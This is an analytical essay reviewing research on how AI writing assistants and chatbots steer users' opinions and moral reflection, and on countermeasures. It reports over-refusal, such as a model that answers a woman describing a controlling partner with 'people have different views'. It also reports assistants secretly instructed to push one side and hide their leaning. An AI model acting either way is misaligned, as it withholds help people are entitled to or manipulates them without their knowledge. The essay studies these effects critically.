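A writing assistant's suggestions can make its users' writing more alike, even though the users may never see each other's text. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans each write three short essays, on their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. The researchers randomly assigned people in each country to write alone or with suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

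In this experiment, unlike most with writing assistants, the researchers didn't tell the model to favour anything. They considered asking for American suggestions but found that the model already made them by default. Its most common suggestions included "is pizza because" and "is christmas because". It adapted when the writer's text mentioned something Indian, so people who knew what they wanted to say could get more suitable suggestions by starting to write it.

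Indian participants who used the assistant wrote more like Americans than Indians who wrote alone did. Their style changed as well as their subjects, and some described Indian food and festivals as a Western outsider might. On average, 53 per cent of the text in Indians' essays came from the model, compared with 42 per cent in Americans'.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians edited suggestions in significantly more tasks than Americans did, 63.5 per cent compared with 59.4. This result is unreliable because their test treated 100 resamples of the same tasks for each country as separate observations, so running more resamples would have made the difference look more significant. The spread of the resampled results implies a standard error of about 6 points for the difference, so a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

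The main finding, that a default model shifts people's writing in a consistent direction, is better supported, but it doesn't show that their values changed. After writing, participants filled in a survey of personal values, which the researchers used to confirm that Indians and Americans differed. Comparing the survey answers of Indians who had used the assistant with those of Indians who hadn't would roughly test whether it affected their values, though with 60 people it could detect only a large effect.

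### The lock-in hypothesis

If people's writing becomes more like a model's, and developers train later models on that writing, the model's leanings could reinforce themselves. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could eventually entrench false beliefs in a whole population. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

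In the mathematical model, one AI and many users try to estimate an unknown number. Users combine their own observations with the AI's estimate, and the AI learns from the users' estimates. But those estimates already include what the AI told them earlier, so everyone counts the same evidence again and becomes too confident. Lock-in occurs when

(number of users) × (AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI) > 1

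A trust of 1 means treating another's estimate as equally reliable to one's own. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.2, the product of the three numbers is 4, so confidence quadruples with each round trip from the AI to the users and back. New observations add confidence only at a steady rate, so eventually they hardly matter. With both values at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the repeated evidence fades and the group finds the right answer.

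But "false" here means only that the group doesn't settle on exactly the right number. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.2, the equations imply that the group would typically settle within a tenth of a single observation's standard deviation of that number, because the early errors of 100 people mostly cancel out. If the AI had a leaning of its own, it wouldn't cancel out, and above the threshold no amount of later evidence would remove it.

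The threshold is also harder to reach if the AI learns something like an average of its users' opinions. With 100 users, its trust in each would be about 0.01, so lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model is also harder to apply to moral questions, which may have no correct answer for the group to get wrong.

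The simulation replaced numbers with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted, which learned its views from them. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up close together near one end of the scale, even when they started out divided. However, because the same model played everyone, the simulated people shared a leaning in a way that 100 real people wouldn't, so some of the agreement may come from the model and not the feedback loop.

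For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, mainly those related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. By the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

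These records don't show people adopting a model's opinions. Two users arguing opposite sides of abortion would mention many of the same concepts, and a new version can change what people use a chatbot for. The records also don't show that newer versions had learned from users whom earlier ones had influenced. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users. Such experiments could show whether the replies narrow what people write about, but testing the whole loop would also require training a new model on what those people wrote afterwards.

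## How guiding reflection differs from supporting it

Someone who changes their answer to a moral question after talking with a chatbot may have learned something, deferred to a source that sounded expert, grown tired of arguing, or been manipulated. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that designers who aim for such changes risk mistaking weaker conviction for better thinking.

Support would have improved her thinking without choosing her conclusion, whereas guidance would have influenced the conclusion itself. A single good question can do both. To distinguish them, researchers could tell her about the influence and see whether she keeps her new view, ask for her reasons, check later whether she still endorses the view, or find out whether a tool with the opposite leaning would have led her to the same view. Only the last of these tests directly for guidance. The other tests are better evidence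 of whether she could accept the influence.

### Disclosing the influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision. It uses "persuasion" to mean openly offering someone arguments or incentives, and "coercion" to mean leaving her only one acceptable option. In both cases she knows what is happening and decides accordingly. Manipulation works without her awareness, or by undermining assumptions she can usually rely on.

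In two of their examples, someone loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him haven't manipulated him, because he can see what they are doing and resist it or give in. Other friends want him to stay sober, so they post articles about alcohol and weight gain where he will probably see them, without telling him why. They have manipulated him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink.

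The definition therefore doesn't depend on whether the decision improves or worsens. Susser and colleagues contrast it with the philosopher Robert Noggle's theory, in which manipulators push beliefs, desires or emotions away from an ideal, such as by making someone believe a falsehood or feel guilt that doesn't fit the situation. Noggle's theory has more trouble explaining the case of the friends who posted accurate articles.

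An influence can be open even if people don't know the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a frightening picture on a cigarette packet know roughly why it is there. But if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden. Similarly, a writer may assume that autocomplete predicts her own next words, so its influence is hidden if it has been secretly instructed to argue one side.

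The ethics coach in the Hong Kong experiment was instructed not to reveal which way it was guiding people. A useful test would be to show participants those instructions. If they then returned to their first ratings, the secrecy had probably helped to shift their ratings in the first place.

The test fails for one-sided writing assistants. In the 2026 experiment, neither a warning nor a debriefing about the assistant's bias reduced the shift in opinion, but that doesn't show that opinions had shifted for good reasons. Susser and colleagues hold that once we become aware of an outside influence, we weigh it like any other consideration, but most participants denied that they had been influenced. Disclosure can also undo learning, since someone who hears that a campaign group paid for an argument may reject it even if it is sound.

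Susser and colleagues also count influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it to be hidden. They argue that people expect to be affected by causes they are unaware of, but don't expect others to meddle in secret. By this definition, a model's leaning isn't manipulation if the developer neither wanted it nor knew about it, however much it influences people. The case is harder if the developer measures the leaning and releases the model without telling anyone.

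The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection, whether or not the influence is hidden. This definition might cover an autocomplete that interrupts a writer's thinking. But someone has to decide how much engagement is sufficient, and Susser and colleagues object that this decision is itself a value judgement.

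### Asking for reasons

Asking for reasons is a better way to detect deference. Someone who followed ChatGPT's unexplained advice in the trolley experiments might be able to give no reason for her verdict except that the adviser agreed with it. Asking could also reveal that a tired person gave in to end the conversation. Neither result proves that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, object to deference only when it has effects such as value judgements that are inauthentic to the person's own values.

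This test fails in the case of the woman choosing between a distant job and her father. She can give three good reasons for staying after conversation A, or three equally good reasons for going after conversation B. She passes either way because the test covers only the reasons she has, not the ones that never came up.

A stricter version would ask her to make the best case for the other choice and explain why it weighs less. After conversation A, she would have to think of the money and the possible resentment herself. This would catch many omissions, but not a change in how she weighs the reasons. She might list all six reasons and still have taken the idea that a promise outweighs resentment from the tool.

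Asking for reasons also favours people who are good with words. A nurse who has cared for dying patients for thirty years may rightly sense that a treatment is cruel without being able to say why, while a good debater can defend either side. An AI that supplies ready-made reasons makes it easier for people to justify their views but doesn't improve their judgement.

### Waiting for endorsement

Waiting is a fairly good way to tell whether someone agreed to something because they were tired. If a man agrees at midnight to send his brother an AI-written letter cutting off contact, and is appalled by it the next morning, the letter probably didn't express his considered view.

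Later endorsement is a poor test for influence that changes what someone cares about. Like the man deciding about a care home, a successfully steered person judges the result by their new priorities and may endorse it as sincerely as someone who has learned something. The ethics coach's effect on moral ratings seems to have lasted at least partly for two weeks, so waiting that long might not have exposed the influence.

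Requiring a person's endorsement in advance avoids this circle but rules out too much. A man brought up to believe that women shouldn't vote might refuse to get an education or join a cult if he knew that either would change his mind. He might also be grateful afterward for either one, so his approval, before or after, doesn't distinguish the education from the cult.

A more demanding standard for endorsement would be to show the woman with the job offer both conversations, tell her where each tends to lead, and ask whether she still stands by her decision. If she does, her endorsement takes the influence into account. But someone would first have to find out where the other conversation would have led.

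### Comparing tools with opposite leanings

If a tool only supports reflection, reversing its leaning shouldn't change what people conclude. Conversations A and B would fail this test if the woman stayed after one and left after the other.

The 2023 experiment on social media allows a rough calculation. Counting shifts in favour of social media as positive, the favourable assistant's effect on survey answers was d = +0.22 and the critical assistant's was −0.19. Each is the sum of a part that both assistants share and a part that changes sign with the assistant's side:

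part that follows the tool's side = (0.22 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.205

part common to both = (0.22 − 0.19) / 2 = 0.015

About 0.2 of the shift in opinion is toward the side the assistant favored, and about 0.015 is common to both assistants. If the assistants had only helped people think, and more thought made people slightly fonder of social media, both effects might have been +0.1. The common part would then be 0.1, and the part that depends on the assistant's side would be zero.

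With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.06 for the part of the effect that depends on which side the tool takes and 0.11 for the part that is the same for either side. The tool's side therefore clearly matters. The shared part could be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.12, so a modest shared effect is still possible.

Almost all of the average shift depended on which side the researchers had chosen, so by this measure the assistants guided people. Knowing only that a participant had used a writing assistant wouldn't have been enough to predict which way she would move.

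This result doesn't show that the two assistants manipulated people, or that nobody learned anything. A juror who hears only the prosecutor and one who hears only the defence lawyer may each learn something true and still end up further apart in their opinions. Most of what people learned from the two assistants could have moved them apart in the same way, and would then count toward the 0.205. The common part doesn't measure learning either, since it would include the effects of anything else the assistants shared, such as the effort of dealing with interruptions.

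The calculation also uses group averages, so it would miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out, as changes caused by sycophancy can. People stated their views shortly after the task, so the gap between the groups might not have lasted.

The test's biggest gap for studying the model's own values is that it can't separate a leaning both tools share from real learning. Both assistants ran on GPT-3, so any default leaning that survived the instructions would have been part of the effect common to both, together with real learning. Similarly, two reflection tools could disagree about whether the woman should take the job but both treat the decision as hers alone, although her family might see it as one to make together. If she reaches the same conclusion with either tool, the shared assumption may be the reason.

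It can also be harmless if she would reach different decisions with different friends. If her reasons are evenly balanced, even a slight difference between two careful friends could tip the decision. Comparing the two outcomes would show that the friends influenced her decision, but she may have no complaint about it.

### The argument about idealised morality

When asked what makes a moral view right for a person, some philosophers answer that it is the view she would reach under better conditions. If reflection depends on the helper, that answer may be in trouble. The argument goes as follows:

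1. Where a person's reflection ends depends partly on who or what helps her reflect.
2. If the helper is an AI model, its leaning comes from its builder.
3. So the person alone doesn't fix where her reflection ends, and the builder has a share in it.

The first premise is enough to show that she doesn't determine the endpoint alone. The second only identifies who else does, and it is roughly true as long as "comes from its builder" includes things the builder didn't choose, such as the opinions of the millions of people who wrote the training text.

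The first premise has experimental support, but only for brief tasks, mostly with tools instructed to take a side. A defender of idealised morality can accept that a hurried writer depends on her assistant but deny that she would still depend on it after considering everything. So the argument also needs the premise that some of the dependence remains however good the conditions become. Whether that is true depends on what idealisation involves.

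### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in 1971. A person adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases to fit each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, she reaches equilibrium when she is no longer inclined to revise any of them.

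The woman writing about the death penalty might start from the principle that the state should never kill anyone. She then considers a police officer who shoots a gunman firing into a crowd, and it seems to her that the officer did the right thing. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, describe four ways to handle such a conflict. She could:

- dismiss her reaction and keep the principle
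- set the case aside and come back to it later
- change the principle, perhaps to "the state should never kill someone who is no longer a threat"
- apply the principle less strictly, so that it tolerates some exceptions

The method doesn't determine which she should choose, so two people who start with the same principle and reactions could choose differently and end up with different moral views, without either making a mistake.

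Baumgaertner and Lassiter explored this with a computer model in which simulated people refine a rule as they meet new cases, each described by yes-or-no features. Each person reached an equilibrium, but groups found it surprisingly hard to converge on a small number of them. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath had earlier attributed such disagreement to people's different starting points. In the model, people could diverge even when they started with the same rules, shared intuitions about the cases and handled conflicts in similar ways.

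The researchers made assumptions that favoured success, so they expect real people reflecting alone to do no better. That inference is only as reliable as the model, which represents a moral situation as a short list of features. The researchers suspect that when real communities agree, they do so partly because people influence one another.

An AI helper can have the same kind of influence by choosing which hard cases to raise and suggesting how to resolve them. Suppose the woman tests a principle against five hard cases, and it survives only if she keeps it after each one. If she has a 50 per cent chance of keeping it each time on her own, its chance of surviving all five is 3 per cent. A helper that raises each chance to 70 per cent raises the overall chance to 17 per cent. If everyone who used the same model came to agree, their agreement would be weak evidence that reflection had led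 them to the right answer, because the model's influence could also explain it.

### Ideal advisers

Other theories appeal to a better-informed version of the person. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for him. The better-informed Lonnie starts from Lonnie's own psychology, whereas Roderick Firth's ideal observer gives everyone the same verdict.

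The example is convincing because Lonnie already wants to feel better and lacks only a fact. The woman with the job offer may know every relevant fact and still not know how much a promise to her mother should count.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that a single adviser may be unable to have all the relevant information. To compare two lives, she would need to know what each is like from the inside, but knowing one can change how she experiences the other. A person who remembers city life can't experience an Amish life the way someone who has known nothing else does. If the adviser tries the lives one after another, the order may affect which she prefers.

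In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that idealising a person produces too many ideal selves to settle what she ought to do, though he thinks the problem has a solution. Learning the same facts in a different order, or with a different helper, could produce a different self. Someone then has to decide which procedure produces the self whose advice counts.

Even if everyone uses the same procedure for reflection, such as full information combined with vivid imagination, whoever designs it has to make moral judgements. For example, vividly imagining an execution and vividly imagining the murder that led to it push people toward opposite conclusions, and no fact determines how long they should spend on each.

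The woman's present preferences could instead determine the procedure for reflection. But she may be undecided about how to reflect as well as about what to do, and some people would prefer a procedure that never exposes them to the other side. Letting her idealised preferences choose the procedure is circular, because someone must first settle how to idealise her. People also tend to trust whatever process gave them their present values, so many different procedures would lead her to approve of the one she went through. Her later endorsement is a weak test of a procedure for the same reason.

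These difficulties make the missing premise plausible. More time and information would remove some of the helper's influence, especially influence that comes from leaving things out, but they wouldn't settle how to weigh what remains.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies a similar idea to all of humanity. He asks what goal to give a superintelligent AI, and he doesn't want its programmers to write their own moral principles into it. He proposes that the AI work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agree.

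He describes three ways in which working out someone's wishes can go badly. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable, and "muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a short-distance result once she heard the explanation, but at a long distance she would find her own supposed wish incomprehensible.

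Yudkowsky largely accepts that the builder influences the outcome. He writes that different starting procedures might all lead to essentially the same endpoint, or to different ones, each best by its own standard. He says that the programmers' choices will make huge differences, and that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision. He doesn't think this defeats the proposal, because the programmers can try not to give themselves extra influence and can design the process so that humanity's extrapolated wishes can rewrite it.

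He recommends more caution for people who help their friends. They should act on a guess about what a friend would want only if the friend would readily agree, because such guesses are unreliable and people are too fond of interfering for others' own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to the friend.

This would be a sensible rule for an assistant too. When the woman says she has thought about her father's falls and still wants the job, the assistant should stop pressing the point. The rule doesn't help with considerations the assistant never raises.

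### Replies to the argument

Teachers, friends and parents also influence the conclusions people reach through reflection, and few of us would want to have grown up without them. Susser and colleagues similarly call the person free of outside influence a fiction. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they describe an autonomous person as part author of her own life. On that view, nobody determines their conclusions alone, and this needn't worry anyone.

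I think this reply answers the objection that dependence on a helper is bad in itself, but it doesn't show that every helper is equally acceptable. The woman has known her brother all her life, so she can allow for his views on family duty, and he knows their father. She can't allow for a model's leaning on the same question if she doesn't know what it is, and the model's developer may never have measured it. She may also have chosen the assistant for an unrelated reason, such as its help with spreadsheets.

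No helper is completely neutral, because any question draws attention to something, and a helper that says nothing leaves the person with whatever she happened to think of first. But helpers can differ in how far they guide. If replacing one tool with its opposite shifts people's views by 0.4 standard deviations, and replacing another with its opposite shifts them by 0.05, the second tool guides much less. It may also be less useful if it does this by avoiding every difficult question.

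Some influence also leads to moral progress. Yudkowsky asks what people in 1800 would have thought of America in 2000. Even many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A helper that never changed anyone's conclusions would have left slave owners' views as they were. Anyone who believes that moral views can improve should want some of the influences that improve them.

But the same methods can also make views worse. The ethics coach moved people toward both stricter and more lenient judgements of the same kinds of behaviour, and these shifts can't both have been improvements. If a tool influences people through better reasons, the tool with the stronger case should move them further than its opponent. The two assistants in the social media experiment had about the same effect, which is unsurprising because there are good arguments on both sides of that question. Repeating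 the comparison on a question that almost everyone considers settled, such as whether slavery was wrong, would mostly measure how firmly people hold their views. A newer moral question on which one side has much stronger arguments would be more informative, but people would have to agree on which side that was.

Finally, different helpers may still lead the woman to some of the same conclusions. Her possible ideal selves might disagree about the job but all agree that she shouldn't leave her father without any care. That agreement would make some choices mistakes for her, even if it left others open. The computer model is evidence that full agreement is hard to reach, but not that every conclusion is reachable through reflection.

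Researchers can partly test whether different assistants lead people to the same answer on a particular question. The opposed assistants left their users 0.41 standard deviations apart after a few minutes of writing. An experiment could have people reflect for several weeks, each with one of two opposed assistants, and measure the gap every week. If the gap shrank from 0.41 to 0.05, more time would have removed most of the dependence on the assistant. If it stayed near 0.4 even among people who had considered every argument that either assistant raised, the first premise would apply to careful reflection as well as to hurried survey answers.

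## What reduces steering

In the social media experiment, two assistants with opposite instructions left their users' opinions about 0.4 standard deviations apart. A countermeasure reduces steering if it shrinks a gap like that. Few studies measure this, and most record something easier to count, such as how much of the AI's text people keep or how often they repeat its mistakes.

### Telling users what a model values

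Warning users that the assistant was biased didn't reduce steering in the 2026 autocomplete experiments, but users can't tell from a general warning which views the assistant favours. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific intervention in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*.

Researchers asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, at least ten times each, and made a bar chart of its answers. The chart showed family, friends and work as very important, religion as not very important, and politics as not important at all. Then 76 Americans and 73 Indians each wrote two short personal texts, such as one about a favourite food or an email asking for leave, with inline suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups and measured what share of each finished text came from the AI.

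| What people did before writing | Share of text from the AI |
|---|---|
| Answered the values questions themselves | 36% |
| Saw the AI's values | 24% |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values | 30% |
| Answered the questions, then saw both sets of answers compared | 32% |

The paper's headline figure, a 20 per cent reduction in reliance, is an average over the three groups that saw the chart. Only the group that saw it without first answering the survey questions differed significantly from the comparison group, which had answered them before writing. Answering 15 questions about God and politics may have made the comparison group slightly more willing to let the AI write about their favourite food. Among people who had answered the questions first, the chart made no significant difference.

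The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. The test counted each person's two texts as separate observations, although someone who relies on the AI in one text will probably do so in the other. If the correlation between the two were 0.5, the test statistic would fall from 2.54 to about 2.07, just below the roughly 2.17 needed to meet the researchers' own threshold.

Even if the reduction is real, it shows only that people used fewer suggestions. The study didn't test whether the chart changed anyone's attitudes, and its topic, a favourite festival, isn't a contested question. Suggestions can also influence people who don't use them. In the autocomplete experiments, people who accepted no suggestions still shifted their attitudes. Most of the suggestions in the chart study were neutral toward the values shown in the chart, so people can't have used fewer mainly because they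 spotted those values in the text.

A more encouraging, though exploratory, result is that among people who saw the chart, those whose social values differed most from the AI's relied on it least. If the same held for opinions, describing a model's values would help protect the people who differ most from it against steering, while those who already agreed with it would use it as before. Testing this would take a chart and an essay about the death penalty, with surveys some weeks before and after. The chart would also have to be accurate, which is difficult because a model's answers depend so much on how the question is worded.

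### Forming a judgement first

Another common piece of advice is to think before asking the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested a version of it with a simulated medical task. People looked at images of tissue and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. A supposed AI labelled each image "positive" or "negative". It was right except on images with a 40/60 split of colours, which it always labelled wrongly.

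In the third experiment, 99 people classified 40 images alone and then 40 with the AI. Practising alone first didn't protect them, though the researchers had expected it to. Errors on the 40/60 images rose from 7 per cent to 37 per cent once the AI was on. Another 98 people did the two parts in the opposite order. Their error rate was 37 per cent with the AI and still 33 per cent after it was switched off. About four in five participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

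It is uncertain how far this applies to moral questions, because the image task had a right answer on the screen that anyone could find by looking carefully. People might defer to an AI less about abortion, where they already have convictions, or more about an unfamiliar dilemma, where they have nothing to check the advice against. Practising on other images also differs from judging the case at hand before seeing the AI's answer.

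*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested that second kind of independence. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed toward guilt or all toward innocence. A fictitious AI estimated the probability of guilt, and in the third case its estimate contradicted the witnesses. Some people judged the defendant before seeing the estimate and others afterwards. When the AI was wrong, those who had judged before seeing its estimate were more accurate.

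That is partly true by design, since people can't be misled by an estimate they haven't seen. The practical question is whether they keep a sound judgement once the AI contradicts it. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who answered before seeing it did better and followed it less than those who saw it first, but some who answered first still followed it.

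So committing to a judgement on the case itself seems to help more than general practice, at least where there is a correct answer. The woman with the job offer could try this by writing down her decision and her reasons on both sides before she opens the assistant. If one-sided suggestions work mainly by bringing some reasons to mind and crowding out others, her list should help because it would include the reasons that were crowded out.

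However, someone who has just committed to a view by writing it down may defend it against good arguments as well as bad ones. For roughly that reason, Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions in advance. An experiment on commitment would need to include some arguments that ought to change people's minds, and check that they still did.

Thinking before using a chatbot also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision about a civic problem. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. People who started without the chatbot wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes, but worse ones when they had 10. The researchers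 scored how well people reasoned from the documents and didn't measure whether the chatbot changed their opinions. Still, the result suggests that thinking first is better suited to decisions people can take time over, such as a father's care, than to quick replies.

It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from thinking or just from waiting. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) uses a design that can separate these. One group gets access to the AI only after contributing enough to an essay themselves. Each person in a second group is matched with someone in the first and gets access at the same time, however much they have written. Adding an opinion survey would make this design a good test of steering.

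A person's first judgement may not be independent of AI. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) examines whether students accept AI suggestions less readily if they must justify them in writing. Each student drafted a proposal before the experiment. In 46 per cent of the 129 responses, the student reported having used AI for the draft, mostly to improve the writing. In 17 responses, AI had supplied research, ideas or text.

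### Changing where and how suggestions appear

*Reactive Writers*, in which Bhat and colleagues trace how co-writing turns writers into evaluators, ends with several design proposals that they didn't test. A tool could offer inline completions only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that might change her topic or stance could appear less often, in a sidebar she has to choose to look at. The tool could also offer several alternatives instead of one polished sentence, with cues showing how each would change the surrounding text.

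Alternatives seem most useful when the model leans only weakly to one side, as default models are likely to. If a tool drew three full sentences independently from the 2023 assistant, which supported its side 86 per cent of the time, all three would support that side 64 per cent of the time (0.86³), so the writer would usually be choosing between three versions of the same opinion. With a model that favours one side 60 per cent of the time, the three sentences would include both sides 72 per cent of the time. A tool could also be made to offer one suggestion from each side, but someone would have to decide what the sides are.

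A sidebar would interrupt the writer less, but it might still steer them. The fixed list of arguments in the 2026 experiments was also separate from the writing, and it still had some effect.

The form of an AI's help may affect how much it steers people. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people's answers resembled the AI's most when it gave them a finished answer, and less when it gave them an outline. The answers were similar in wording, structure, and which aspects of the subject they described favourably or unfavourably. The last of these is the closest to opinion. The researchers then built an interface that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's. People who tried it while thinking aloud used it to decide when to rephrase and how much of the AI's influence they wanted.

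Such a display could also mislead, because a writer who sees a high score can lower it by changing the words and keeping the argument. To reduce steering, a more useful display would list the topics that came from the AI, or the obvious topics that neither the writer nor the AI had mentioned, though a model would probably have to draw up that list too.

The most drastic way to reduce steering is to leave AI out of the reflective step. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for people who design AI products. It has 24 cards, each with a value, a definition and questions to consider, and a blank chart on which designers can set two values against each other. The researchers deliberately excluded AI so that designers would judge for themselves which values and harms matter.

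Thirty designers watched videos of the first version and rated the cards 5.9 out of 7 for usefulness. Another 12 used a later version in a design exercise and interviews, and the researchers report that it encouraged them to reflect on values. The researchers didn't compare it with a version that included AI, so the study can't show that leaving AI out affected the conclusions people reached.

The cards have their own bias, because the researchers chose the 24 values and wrote the questions. But unlike a chatbot, a fixed deck doesn't adapt its next question to someone's first answer. She can also lay all the cards on a table and notice what is missing. The drawback is that she gets no help with her particular situation, such as a question about whether her brother could share the care.

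### Training models to be even-handed

Changing the model would help users who never read a warning or write anything down first. OpenAI and Anthropic both train for even-handedness and publish scores for it, but those scores measure what models write, not how it affects readers. The best evidence that balanced output steers less is indirect. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models that were not told to persuade mostly took no side and had no detectable effect. A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same model, only one of which was trained for even-handedness.

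Even-handedness can also mean several things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could reflect varied human values. Suppose many people ask whether assisted dying should be legal, and 70 per cent of the population thinks it should.

- An Overton pluralistic model gives every user the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. Its reply would include the case from personal choice, the worry about pressure on disabled people, and religious objections.
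- A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective the user requests. A Catholic could ask for an answer within Catholic teaching, and a secular liberal for one that starts from autonomy.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives different answers on different occasions, in the same proportions as the population. About 70 per cent of its replies would support legalisation and 30 per cent would oppose it.

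These would affect users quite differently. Suppose a one-sided reply moves its reader 5 points toward its side. A model that always gave the majority's answer would move the average 5 points toward the majority. The distributional model would move 70 per cent of people toward the majority and 30 per cent away from it, for an average of 2 points toward it. But each reader would still move 5 points, in a direction decided by chance, much like people who read one of ChatGPT's inconsistent answers to the trolley problem. The Overton reply might not move the average at all, if the reasons on each side were about equally persuasive.

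For someone thinking through a moral question, the Overton form therefore seems the best of the three. But someone has to decide which views are "reasonable", and the reader can't tell when one has been left out. An answer with three arguments for a position and one against could also look balanced to a person who has never heard two other arguments against it. The steerable form lets the user choose the perspective, but she has to know which one she wants, and the form could entrench the one she already has. Models also imitated groups poorly in tests with OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA.

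Sorensen and colleagues also present evidence that standard tuning makes models less distributionally pluralistic, which fits text-davinci-003's near-certain answers to the Pew questions. The roadmap defines these goals and suggests how to measure them in a model's output, but it doesn't test their effect on users.

### Why neutrality can only be approximated

In their 2025 paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral about politics. People disagree about where the neutral point is, and it differs between countries and decades. Training data, developers' choices and the user's own messages all introduce some bias. Full neutrality wouldn't always be desirable either, since few people want a model to be neutral about slavery.

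"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" uses Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describes ways to get closer to it. In a single reply, a model can decline the question, present several reasonable views or disclose its bias. A developer can apply one standard across a whole system and publish how the system behaves. A society can have many models with different leanings, so that no single one influences everybody.

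Researchers can compare tools with opposite leanings without knowing the neutral opinion on an issue such as assisted dying. The comparison can show that one model steers people less than another, though not that it is neutral. This avoids the objection that "closer to neutral" has no meaning if neutrality is impossible, since there is no agreed point to be close to.

Declining to judge is the simplest way to try to avoid steering, and often the most harmful. Suppose a woman writes that her partner reads her messages, controls her money and gets angry when she sees friends, and asks whether this is normal. A model that replies that people have different views about relationships avoids pressing its values on her. But it also withholds what most friends, and any decent counsellor, would tell her, and she may well conclude that there are two sides to it.

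A man who asks whether to move his mother into a care home loses less when the model declines to answer than someone whose question has a widely agreed answer, because thoughtful people would disagree about what he should do. He might still want to know what usually goes wrong in such decisions, and an overly cautious model may leave that out. Developers could limit refusals to questions without a moral consensus, but deciding whether a question belongs in that group, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, is itself a moral judgement.

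A middle course is for the assistant to give the reasons but withhold its verdict. This keeps most of the information but doesn't rule out steering, since conversations A and B involved steering without a verdict.

### Legal rules on bias and manipulation

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models should be accurate when people ask for facts or analysis, and should acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers shouldn't intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their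 procedures.

The order covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't directly protect someone using a chatbot at home, though a company may sell much the same model to both. Because the neutrality principle includes the word "intentionally", it doesn't seem to cover an unintended leaning that came from the training text or from the tastes of the people who rated outputs. The truth-seeking principle has no such limit, but it concerns facts and analysis more than moral judgements, such as how much weight to give a promise. The order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, which many Americans would dispute, so applying the order requires the kind of judgement that Jillian Fisher and her colleagues say nobody can make neutrally.

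Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

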